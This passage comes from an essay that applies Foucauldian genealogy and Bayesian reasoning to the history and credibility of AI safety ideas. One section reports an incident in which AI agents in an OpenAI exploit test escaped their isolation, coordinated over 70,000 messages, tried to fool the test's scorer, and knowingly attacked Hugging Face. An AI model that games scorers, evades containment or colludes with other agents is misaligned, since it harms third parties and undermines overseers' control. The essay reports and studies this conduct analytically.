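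John Burden, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, who traced the field from Turing to the present, have worked on AI risk themselves. People in their position depend on a field funded by donors and governments, and a history in which speculation matures into a rigorous discipline helps to justify that funding. One can swap the names in such a history, starting with Norbert Wiener's 1960 article. Historians of computer ethics also count Wiener as a founder, with at least as good a claim, since he worried about automation and weapons. If an ethics researcher described his article as the beginning of today's work on biased software, safety researchers would probably object that Wiener had other things in mind. They would be right, and the same objection applies to their own list of founders.

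Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues at Princeton studied how the AI safety community sustains itself, and they do not belong to it. Most sociologists work for universities and have a professional interest in finding that communities shape what their members believe. A paper concluding that people joined because the arguments were good would be harder to publish in their field. Ahmed and her colleagues describe an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* with a group, finds the forums and takes a job at an AI company. The same kind of story could be told about a student who reads a book about algorithmic discrimination, attends a summer school and takes a job at a campaign group. If the second story sounds like education and the first like recruitment, the difference comes from the teller's sympathies.

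Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to eugenics, have personal histories with the people they describe. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models; she says the company fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. She also runs a research institute that competes with other causes for funding. Torres wrote about existential risk as a member of that community before becoming one of its critics. Both therefore have reasons to want a damaging story. Their histories also gave them knowledge that outsiders lack, since a former member knows which old mailing lists to read.

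Gebru and Torres fare worse than the others when the names are swapped. Several leading members of the Fabian Society, the British socialist group that helped found the Labour Party, favoured eugenics. Somebody could trace the welfare state back to them through shared memberships and conclude that it has a eugenic foundation. Most people who admire the welfare state would ask for evidence that the eugenics had survived in its policies. Gebru and Torres might answer that AI companies are far more powerful than their critics. That is a good reason to investigate the companies first, but not to accept weaker evidence about them.

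Knowing where a historian stands does not show that the history is false. For example, Transformer criticised the AI safety community's insularity even though the two share a main funder. Readers can use this knowledge to decide which claims to check first, namely those the historian would have been sorry to find untrue.

### Erudition and injustice

In section 1, Foucault demands "relentless erudition" and wants genealogists to build their accounts from small truths, using a rigorous method. In section 7, he says that all knowledge rests on injustice. If so, it is hard to see why anyone should spend years on archival research.

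In his essay, Nietzsche says that people who act are unjust because they forget most things in order to do one thing. Injustice in this sense is partiality, since attending to one thing means neglecting others that also deserve attention. For instance, a historian of AI safety who follows the mailing lists will be unjust to engineers who worked on failing machines and never joined a list. But the historian's dates can still be right or wrong, and getting them right takes erudition.

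Foucault also considers the historian's motives, and he finds instinct, cruelty and malice in the will to know. Such motives are compatible with erudition, because a historian who dislikes a movement may check its documents more carefully than one who likes it.

Foucault then adds that nobody has a right to truth or a foundation for it, even in the act of knowing. Harcourt connects this with a theory Foucault was developing at the time, in which people invented knowledge first and truth later. Foucault described the invention of truth in a lecture at McGill University in April 1971, and in Rio de Janeiro two years afterwards he argued that knowledge has no natural affinity with the world. Whatever the merits of the theory, historians cannot use it in their work, because nobody can get the date of a letter wrong unless there is a right date. Historians can accept that they are partial and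 have mixed motives without also accepting that nobody has a right to truth.

### Habermas's three charges

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thinks the problem affects Foucault's whole method. Habermas (1986), in *The Genealogical Writing of History*, uses the historian Paul Veyne's example of the end of gladiator fights in the late Roman Empire. One explanation is that Christianity made people more humane. A historian working in Foucault's way says that the rulers had stopped treating the people as a flock of sheep and started treating them as children who needed bringing up. On this account, the reasons people gave at the time are only products of the new form of rule. Habermas thinks a historian who treats reasons this way will fall into presentism and relativism and rely on hidden norms.

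Habermas uses "presentism" to mean that historians who claim to look at the past from outside are really arranging it around their own time. He points out that Foucault, in his histories of madness, punishment and sexuality, measures earlier periods against modern disciplinary power, the constant watching and training that he found in prisons, schools and hospitals. Foucault has a reasonable reply. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975) he said that he was writing a history of the present, not a history of the past in terms of the present. He took his question from the present, asking how prison came to seem the obvious punishment, but had to find the answer in the archives. Presentism does harm when historians take the answer from the present too, as when someone finds the alignment problem in *Frankenstein*.

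The charge of relativism is more serious. If claims to truth are only effects of power, so are Foucault's own. His books could then be better than the sciences he attacked only in the sense of displacing them. Habermas considers Foucault's attempt in the 1970s to escape this problem by siding with knowledge that experts dismiss, such as what patients and nurses know about an asylum. Habermas compares this to the argument of the young Georg Lukács, a Marxist philosopher who thought workers could see capitalism more accurately because their interest was everybody's interest. But Foucault did not believe that any group had such a privilege, since on his own theory rebels who win merely set up the next hierarchy of knowledge.

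A defender can keep the patients' testimony and give up the theory. The testimony fills a gap because patients know how the staff behave at night. Other people can check their accounts against records and against each other, so nobody has to suppose that suffering makes people infallible. Nancy Fraser, in *Foucault on Modern Power* (1981), describes a modest reading of Foucault that would allow this. On this reading, he sets aside whether a science is true in order to study how it operates, and leaves that question for later. Fraser thinks most of what he wrote points to a stronger relativism, but historians who borrow his method can still adopt the modest version.

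Habermas says that Foucault claimed to describe power without taking sides, yet wrote as a dissident. The sociologist Max Weber also wanted value-free analysis, but he declared the values he started from. Karl Marx held the middle class to its own ideals. Foucault did neither, and Habermas thinks his indictments depend on hidden norms, which are values a writer relies on without admitting it. These include ideas Foucault officially rejected, such as the moral and bodily integrity of persons.

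### Fraser's question

Habermas took much of the last charge from Fraser, an American philosopher who admired Foucault's histories. She asks, "Why is struggle preferable to submission? Why ought domination to be resisted?" She then suggests answers Foucault could give.

Foucault may have been describing society as a strategist describes a battle, without judging it. But strategists can say who is fighting whom, which Foucault declined to do, and describing a battle gives nobody a reason to join a side. He may instead have had new values that owed nothing to liberal ideas of rights and legitimate authority, though Fraser finds no clue to what they were. Or he may have relied on liberal values after all. When Fraser asks what is wrong with the society he describes, in which institutions watch people, she thinks of Kantian answers, such as that it violates people's dignity and autonomy. But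 Foucault treated that framework as an instrument of domination, so on this reading he contradicts himself.

Fraser traces the confusion to the word "power", which Foucault uses for too many things. It covers both the rules for what counts as a proper scientific statement and the act of forcing information out of people. Every social practice involves constraints of some kind, so nobody can object to constraint as such, but it doesn't follow that all constraints are equally acceptable.

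Foucault later drew a distinction of the kind she wanted, between power and domination. *A minimum of domination* (Freyenhagen 2026) relies on an interview from January 1984. In it, Foucault says that every society has relations of power, because people always try to influence one another's conduct, and that the aim should be to play these games "with a minimum of domination". Domination is a relation of power that has become more or less fixed, and those on the losing side have little or no chance of reversing it. A teacher has power over a pupil who can argue, complain or change schools. If the pupil can do none of these things, the relation is close to domination.

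This answers Fraser's complaint about the word, though Foucault gave the answer in an interview thirteen years after the essay on genealogy. Freyenhagen concedes that Foucault remained unclear about whether domination differs from other power in kind or only in degree. He also thinks Fraser and Habermas were wrong to expect a principle with a philosophical foundation. Foucault distrusted norms of that sort, and a commitment can guide someone's work without such a foundation.

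In *Two uses of genealogy*, Koopman offers a different defence. He thinks Foucault used history to make familiar practices into problems, without deciding by history alone whether the practices are good. Foucault could still hold political commitments, but he did not get them from the genealogies. This reply is more practical for historians because it shows where to make the missing argument. Those who object to domination should say so and defend the objection separately from the history.

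The distinction between power and domination also helps describe AI safety's funders. They exercise power when they decide which questions researchers can afford to study. To call this domination, a historian would need to show that researchers who disagreed had no other way to continue their work, for example by finding people who lost a grant for their opinions and could not get work in the field again.

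### Taylor's objection

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor called Foucault's position incoherent. Freyenhagen explains that Taylor took Foucault to be officially neutral and thought nobody could write such condemning books from a neutral position. Foucault exposed evils, but in Taylor's view this did not amount to having standards of his own. Schubert's *Freedom as Critique* also counts Taylor among the critics who said Foucault left no room for freedom, because he described people as so thoroughly the products of power that resistance became inconceivable.

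In the 1984 interview, Foucault answers the complaint about freedom by saying that power exists only between people who are free to some extent, since a person who was merely a thing in somebody else's hands would have no conduct to influence. Even someone with "all power" over another, he says, has it only while the other can still jump out of the window or kill the oppressor. Koopman (2010), in *Revising Foucault*, likewise argues that Foucault never treated power and freedom as simple opposites. Foucault's reply shows that resistance is conceivable, but Taylor could fairly object that people want more than a freedom that may amount only to being able to jump out of a window.

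Freyenhagen answers that a purely negative standard is enough for criticism. One can know that domination is bad and try to reduce it without a theory of the good society, much as a dentist can treat toothache without a theory of happiness. This works well when there is one evil to reduce, but it helps less when reducing one kind of domination increases another. For example, strict government supervision of AI companies might limit their power over the public but give officials a great deal of power over research. Someone choosing between the two needs to say which is worse and why, and "as little domination as possible" does not settle that.

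## Deciding what follows from contingency

Once historians have traced an idea's descent, found the struggles over it, tested what depended on accident and stated their own standpoint, they still have to say what difference their history should make. People who learn that an idea has a contingent history tend to conclude that it is false, that nobody is justified in believing it, that it is bad, or that it would be easy to change. Each of these conclusions needs a premise beyond the history itself, and historians can supply that premise only in some cases.

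### That the idea is false

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses and cattle had hands, they would paint gods that looked like horses and cattle. He was suggesting that the Greeks gave their gods human bodies only because they were human themselves. The gods might still happen to look like us, though most people feel that the remark damages Greek religion. In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, the philosopher Amia Srinivasan (2019) uses the example to explain the genetic fallacy, the mistake of thinking that a belief's origin generally settles whether it is true.

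The logicians Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel named the genetic fallacy in a 1934 textbook and described two forms of it. The first is inventing a history because it would be logical, as when someone who finds it convenient to explain government as a contract supposes that people once met and agreed to one. The second is letting the actual history of a science or an institution replace an analysis of how it works, which is the usual temptation for genealogists.

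Four years later Hans Reichenbach distinguished the context of discovery (where a theory came from) from the context of justification (whether there are good grounds for it). He had lost his post in Berlin in 1933 and was writing in Istanbul. Srinivasan reports that he seems to have drawn the distinction in answer to the Nazis, who condemned theories, including his own, for their "Jewish origin". She adds that if he was right, his reason for drawing it has no philosophical interest.

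A critic can infer from a belief's history that it is false only if its source tends to get such things wrong. A source that is merely careless is not enough. Critics can occasionally show that a source tends to be wrong. In 1944 agents in Britain told German intelligence that the main Allied landing would be near Calais, and a German officer who discovered that the British were running those agents could have concluded that it would be somewhere else. Nobody has shown anything like this about AI safety. Critics say at most that people in the field would have believed in the danger whether or not it was real, and people who believe something regardless of the truth are sometimes right.

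Historical evidence can also refute a belief about the past. According to Srinivasan, the philosopher Raymond Geuss thinks Nietzsche wanted to show that Christians are wrong about where their values came from, which would predictably weaken their belief in those values. Someone who obeys a rule only because God laid it down has less reason to obey it after learning that God did not, but a Christian who values kindness for the good it does still has that reason to be kind.

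Similarly, someone may trust the Singularity Institute's early work because they think its founders wanted to prevent a catastrophe. The founders actually wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, so that reason for trust fails, but any other reasons are unaffected.

### That nobody is justified in believing it

A milder critic grants that the idea may be true and says only that the believers have no good grounds for it. Srinivasan calls this a charge of "alethic indifference", meaning that the belief came from a cause, such as vanity or upbringing, that we have no independent reason to think produces true beliefs on the subject. The critic has to show that the believers would have held the belief almost as readily if it had been false, and that nothing else supports it.

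Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the effect. Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI a 10 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, before hearing what a community of researchers thinks of it. (The figures here are illustrative.) The reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the community would accept the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that it would accept the claim if it were false. If the community is four times as likely to accept a true claim as a false one, the odds become 4 to 9, a probability of 30.8 per cent.

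It may be easier to picture 1,000 claims of this kind, of which 100 are true:

| What the community accepts | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Chance that an accepted claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of true claims, 20% of false ones (ratio 4) | 80 | 180 | 30.8% |
| 90% of true claims, 60% of false ones (ratio 1.5) | 90 | 540 | 14.3% |
| 90% of true claims, 90% of false ones (ratio 1) | 90 | 810 | 10% |

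At a ratio of 1.5, the community would have believed the claim almost regardless of whether it was true, so its agreement barely changes the reader's estimate. At a ratio of 1, the claim's truth would have made no difference, and the estimate returns to 10 per cent. It stays above zero because people who accept nearly everything also accept most true claims. To push it below 10 per cent, a historian would have to show that the community prefers false claims to true ones, as the agents in Britain did. At a ratio of 0.5, the estimate would be 5.3 per cent.

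The same rule shows why independent routes to an idea matter. If a second community with a ratio of 4 reaches the same view independently, the chance rises from 30.8 to 64 per cent. If it took the view from the first community without checking, the chance stays at 30.8 per cent, however many members it has.

All this concerns testimony, meaning how much weight other people's agreement deserves. A reader who has worked through the mathematics of the shutdown button does not need to rely on that agreement. History still matters a little, because a community chooses which arguments to publish, and the reader may never have seen the best replies.

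The ratio is hard to find. Srinivasan imagines a critic who tells her that she would not be a feminist if she had gone to different schools. She replies that she did not simply believe what her teachers told her, but reflected on women's experiences, including her own, and that people with patriarchal beliefs use a worse method. The critic answers that she can call it worse only by assuming feminism is true. Srinivasan thinks there is no neutral way to decide which method a person is using, so the critic has begged the question too.

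The same quarrel can arise over AI. Someone on LessWrong may say that the arguments convinced him, while a critic says that he joined a friendly group. Both sides can look at predictions they agree have come true or failed. In 2000 Yudkowsky feared that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity and hoped to have a self-improving AI by 2010. He was wrong about the AI and has so far been wrong about the nanotechnology. But he and his readers also took powerful AI seriously when most researchers did not, and Hinton and Bengio later moved towards their view. This mixed record suggests a ratio somewhat above 1, but not an exact figure.

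Srinivasan also warns that the critic's argument can defeat itself. If contingent beliefs are unjustified, then so are contingent beliefs about justification. Some critics use the principle that a belief counts as knowledge only if the way someone reached it could not easily have led to a false one. She points out that people are much likelier to accept this principle if they studied philosophy at Oxford in recent years. Critics can avoid this problem by claiming only that one community's agreement on one subject is poor evidence, not that nobody is justified in believing anything they owe to their upbringing.

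People who keep a belief after learning its history have to think that they were lucky in what formed them. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck and thinks it is often reasonable to believe one has had it. William Paley, who argued that nature shows signs of a designer, died four years before Darwin was born. We are luckier than Paley because we have Darwin's evidence, and we can be fairly sure it would have changed his mind. A Christian has much less reason to think that more evidence would convert a Hindu.

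Ideas about AI include both kinds. Whether machines will soon match people at most work is like Paley's question, since evidence can settle it. Whether it matters that trillions of possible people never exist is more like the disagreement between the Christian and the Hindu, and people with a firm view on it should be more troubled to learn that they picked up that view from their friends.

### Evidence from the attack on Hugging Face

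Evidence about AI systems themselves goes into the calculation separately, with its own ratio. In July 2026 OpenAI ran many AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) through ExploitGym, a test of whether they could exploit flaws in software. Hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study dangerous behaviour in AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

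They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had set up a shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later joined the attack. Most were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5 per cent were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

The test's instructions limited each agent to one specified flaw, but an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks were impossible that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the others.

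This is strong evidence that AI agents will sometimes knowingly break rules to reach a goal, and that many of them can organise to do it. It also supports Omohundro's general point about the chess robot, that a harmless goal can give a machine reasons for harmful actions, since a good score on a test is about as harmless a goal as playing chess. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar attacks.

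The attack is much weaker evidence for the rest of Omohundro's argument. Nothing in the findings suggests that the agents were trying to survive or to gain power for its own sake. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, though the agents who recruited them tended to choose those with little left to lose. The impossible tasks also contributed to the attack, so a better test might not have led to one. That is only partly reassuring, since people will go on giving agents impossible tasks by mistake.

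Wijk and colleagues' agreement with OpenAI left out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. Someone who wants to know whether AI might cause human extinction would need answers to all three. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives some separate evidence on the first, reporting that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies.

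The ratio therefore depends on the claim. The attack comes close to proving that agents sometimes break rules knowingly. It is weaker evidence that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, because an attack like this could also easily happen in a future where AI caused expensive accidents that people learned to prevent. A reader who gave that claim a 10 per cent chance, and thought the attack twice as likely if it were true as if it were false, would raise the estimate to 18.2 per cent.

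The investigators' background affects how to read their report, but not whether the attack happened. They work in AI safety, so they might be expected to notice signs of danger. OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied the data and could remove confidential information. They say they noted anything important that it removed. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, and say they could not rule out that it had misled them. Their claims about the agents' motives need the most checking. As The Decoder reported, OpenAI first said that its agents attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, and Wijk and colleagues later found that this was not the main reason. But OpenAI agreed that its agents had carried out the attack, even though it had good reason to want the attack to look smaller.

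One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and feared that it might be the last. A reader commented that the explanation might be simpler, because a system trying very hard to finish a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information or influence its examiner. The comment was meant to be less alarming, but it is close to Omohundro's 2008 argument, in which the robot also acts without malice.

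### That the idea is bad

A bad origin makes an idea bad now only if whatever was wrong at the start still affects it, and only by some standard of what is bad. Historians can sometimes show that the original fault persists, but the standard has to come from elsewhere. Habermas and Fraser thought that Foucault relied on such a standard without acknowledging it.

Srinivasan thinks the best critical histories study what ideas do, whether or not they are true. Her example is the historian Samuel Moyn, who traces the modern language of human rights to the 1970s. He argues that it has helped to justify Western intervention abroad and, because its goal is only for everyone to have enough, has left room for inequality to grow. The philosopher John Tasioulas objects that one might as well blame mercy or love for not doing enough to change the world. Srinivasan replies that Moyn isn't blaming human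 rights but claiming that talk of human rights succeeded partly because it let powerful people keep their position while seeming to serve justice.

An effect cannot bring about its own cause, so a claim like this needs a mechanism. Srinivasan mentions two. Either somebody spread the idea because they wanted the effect, or some process kept the ideas that had the effect and dropped the others, as natural selection keeps useful organs. She admits it is hard to say what that process would be in a society.

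Gebru and Torres make a claim of this kind when they say that companies use the language of safety to avoid accountability. In May 2023 Sam Altman signed the statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the next year his company, OpenAI, opposed California's safety bill. This fits their claim, but also OpenAI's own explanation that Congress, not California, should make such rules. Internal memos would help decide between these explanations. So would comparing how companies that talk a lot about extinction and companies that never mention it have responded to the same bills.

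Foucault's claim that an impious history of morality works as a critique holds for people who honour morality because they believe its origin was pious. Matthieu Queloz generalises the point in *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering*, where his model of how a genealogy works includes the person it is addressed to. Bostrom's email about race should matter a good deal to someone who thought the founders of AI safety were unusually humane, and much less to an engineer who took up the shutdown problem in a computer science course and had never heard of Bostrom.

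Foucault was more cautious by the 1980s. In an interview that Koopman quotes, he warned that everything is dangerous, but said this is different from everything being bad. For example, donors with great influence over a field are dangerous even if all their grants so far have been sensible, because nobody can stop them if they make a mistake. People who confuse calling something dangerous with calling it bad can easily mistake one kind of genealogy for another. A philosophy article listed by Foucault News (2024) calls this the "debunking/problematizing conflation".

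### That the idea is easy to change

A contingent idea is easy to change only if little now holds it in place. Which side of the road people drive on is contingent, yet in 1955 the Swedes voted by roughly five to one against changing from left to right. Their parliament ordered the change anyway, and traffic moved over on 3 September 1967, after years of planning. Things that humans did not invent can change too. Srinivasan cites the feminist Shulamith Firestone's reminder that what is natural need not be necessary. Short sight, for example, is natural, but people correct it with glasses.

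Srinivasan calls changing the world by changing how people describe it "worldmaking". A campaigner who says "sex worker" instead of "prostitute" makes it natural to ask about labour rights. But a new description has to compete with the old one, and the people who stand to lose by it must accept it too. In Nietzsche's story, the slaves came to think themselves good, but the masters also had to come to think themselves evil. Srinivasan says that a system of domination can often absorb the new words and carry on as before, and that successful worldmaking takes judgement, rhetorical skill and luck. President Trump could order his agencies to write "Super Intelligence", but journalists went on writing "AI".

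Foucault came to a similar view about where to look for change. In *What is Enlightenment?*, Foucault (1984) says that historical criticism must be tested against reality, to find the points "where change is possible and desirable" and work out exactly what form that change should take. He distrusted programmes for a whole new society, which he thought had led only to a return of the most dangerous traditions. He preferred the partial changes of the previous twenty years in relations between the sexes, attitudes to authority and ideas about insanity and illness.

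On this advice, someone who wants to change AI safety should say which part. A forum can change its rules for admitting members in an afternoon. Donors could pay for more research by people who doubt that AI is an extinction risk, though it would take some years to learn whether this changed anyone's opinion. Changing a definition in a statute requires a legislature. Beliefs that rest on evidence about AI systems are the hardest to change, since people would still hold them if every donor left. The field kept growing after FTX, one of its donors, collapsed.

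### What contingency does show

Even when all four conclusions fail, a historian can still show that people assembled the idea from parts, so others may accept some parts and reject the rest. A reader who thinks Bostrom's arithmetic about future people is absurd can still worry about machines that resist being switched off. This limits critics as much as believers, since an ugly fact about the descent of one part is little evidence against the others. Members of the field can also work out which parts they believe and why.

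A historian can also show that there were alternatives, which must be ones that somebody held or tried. This counterfactual test comes before any conclusion because something that nobody planned may still have been inevitable. AI safety has had several such alternatives. In 2002 Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above badly programmed superintelligence. In 2008 Legg wanted to make the first powerful AI as safe as possible instead of waiting for a complete theory of friendliness. The White House's 2022 blueprint treated discrimination as a matter of safety. Anyone who thinks that the field had to take its present form should be able to explain why these alternatives lost.

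Finally, a historian can find out who keeps an idea in place now, since they may not be the people who introduced it. Researchers who worried about future machines developed training on human feedback, but AI companies keep using it because it makes their products easier to sell. The worry about extinction began with a few dozen people on mailing lists. Donors, universities, companies and several governments now pay people to think about it, and Hinton and Bengio have made it more credible by endorsing it. Someone who wants to change or defend the idea needs to know about its current supporters more than about Julian Huxley.

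### What genealogy is for

In his essay on Kant, Foucault says that critics should take whatever presents itself as universal, necessary and obligatory and ask how much of it is contingent and "the product of arbitrary constraints". They can then find, in the accidents that made us what we are, the possibility of being, acting or thinking differently. He also rejects the demand to be for or against the Enlightenment, which he calls blackmail. Later philosophers disagree about whether genealogy can do more than open up possibilities.

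Bernard Williams, an English moral philosopher, thought genealogy could justify truthfulness, the practice of telling the truth. Koopman describes how Williams argued for this in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). Williams held that the concept of truth is the same everywhere and has no history, while truthfulness has taken many forms. He began with an imaginary genealogy, arguing that any human society needs some truthfulness, and then gave real histories of how people learned to tell the truth about the past, themselves and their societies. He thought that together these vindicate truthfulness by showing that we can value it for its own sake with a good conscience.

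Koopman doubts that the history provides any of the justification. He thinks the imaginary genealogy is an ordinary thought experiment, and that the real histories show at most why people valued truth at certain times. In his view, Nietzsche makes the same mistake in reverse when he tries to discredit morality. Koopman thinks nobody should use genealogy to prove anything about the present except that it need not be as it is, so he prefers Foucault's more modest use of history.

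Queloz sides with Williams. He argues that tracing something lofty to a low origin need not reduce it to that origin. If the origin is a practical need and not a sinister motive, he says, the history can count in favour of what it produced and even offer guidance. An example from AI would be Wiener's warning that machines may act too fast for their operators to stop them. Any society that builds such machines needs some way of thinking about control. That need is a good reason to have the concept, but it doesn't support a forecast that control will fail.

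Koopman could again say that the need justifies the idea and the history is optional. But people often do not know what need an idea meets until somebody studies how it arose, so Queloz's position seems better, provided that the historian also shows that the need still exists.

Geuss thinks Nietzsche was attacking false beliefs about where Christian values came from. Srinivasan thinks he hardly cared whether moral beliefs were true, and objected to morality because it held back the people most capable of greatness. Her reading fits the preface to the *Genealogy* better, because Nietzsche treats the value of morality as the main question there. But Geuss may still be right about how the book affects its readers. Christians who don't share Nietzsche's concern for exceptional people won't mind if morality holds such people back, though they might mind learning that their idea of goodness began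 in resentment.

Daniele Lorenzini (2020), in *On possibilising genealogy*, thinks that Koopman and most of Foucault's other defenders concede too much when they say that genealogists show people they could live differently but give them no reason to do so. Lorenzini points out that Foucault's histories are full of people who resisted, such as the rebels of Normandy in 1639, medieval mystics who escaped the direction of priests, and patients with hysteria who defied their doctors. He argues that readers who see that they live under a later form of the same power come to belong to a "we" that includes these people, and so acquire a commitment to carry on their struggle. This is his answer to Fraser, who asked why anyone should resist.

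Lorenzini considers the objection that neo-Nazis could write the same kind of history about the defeated Nazis. He replies that theirs would not count, because it starts from a fixed "we" that shuts other people out, while the "we" in Foucault's histories stays open and changes. This is a good reason to reject the neo-Nazis' history, but it is a moral reason that he does not get from genealogy. AI safety raises the same difficulty in a milder form. Employees who resigned from AI companies over safety, campaigners against biased software, and engineers whose colleagues once laughed at them for believing in thinking machines could each write a history of people like themselves who stood up to the powerful. A reader could join any of the three groups, and would have to choose between them on grounds other than these histories.

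Koopman is therefore right that the commitment has to come from elsewhere. But Lorenzini adds something to a bare appeal to contingency. When people in the past refused to go along with an arrangement, their refusal is much better evidence that refusing was possible than the fact that the arrangement had a beginning.

Srinivasan goes further than Foucault in explaining how people bring about change. Those who succeed in changing how others see the world, whom she calls moral prophets, often talk as if they were simply reporting the truth. Her example is the feminist lawyer Catharine MacKinnon, who insisted that male power makes the social world what it is, while knowing that saying so was an attempt to change it. Yudkowsky is similar in some ways. The title of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states a prediction as fact. A genealogist who treats every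 belief as provisional is unlikely to be as persuasive. But people who turned out to be wrong have often talked the same way as moral prophets, so talking this way doesn't show that someone is right.

Williams thought that contingency should not worry us much. The philosopher Richard Rorty had recommended irony, which meant holding firmly to liberal principles while remembering that they were an accident of history. Williams replied that the accident seems disappointing only to somebody who had hoped history would prove that liberalism had to win. We are as much a product of that history as our principles are, and there is no earlier self who could have chosen among all possible outlooks. Srinivasan agrees that we must start from where we are, but denies that we must end up there, since radical movements have often overturned the outlook their members grew up with. On Williams's view, someone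 who came to worry about AI because of a student reading group need not be embarrassed by that, but on Srinivasan's view he should also find out what the people in the other reading groups had to say.
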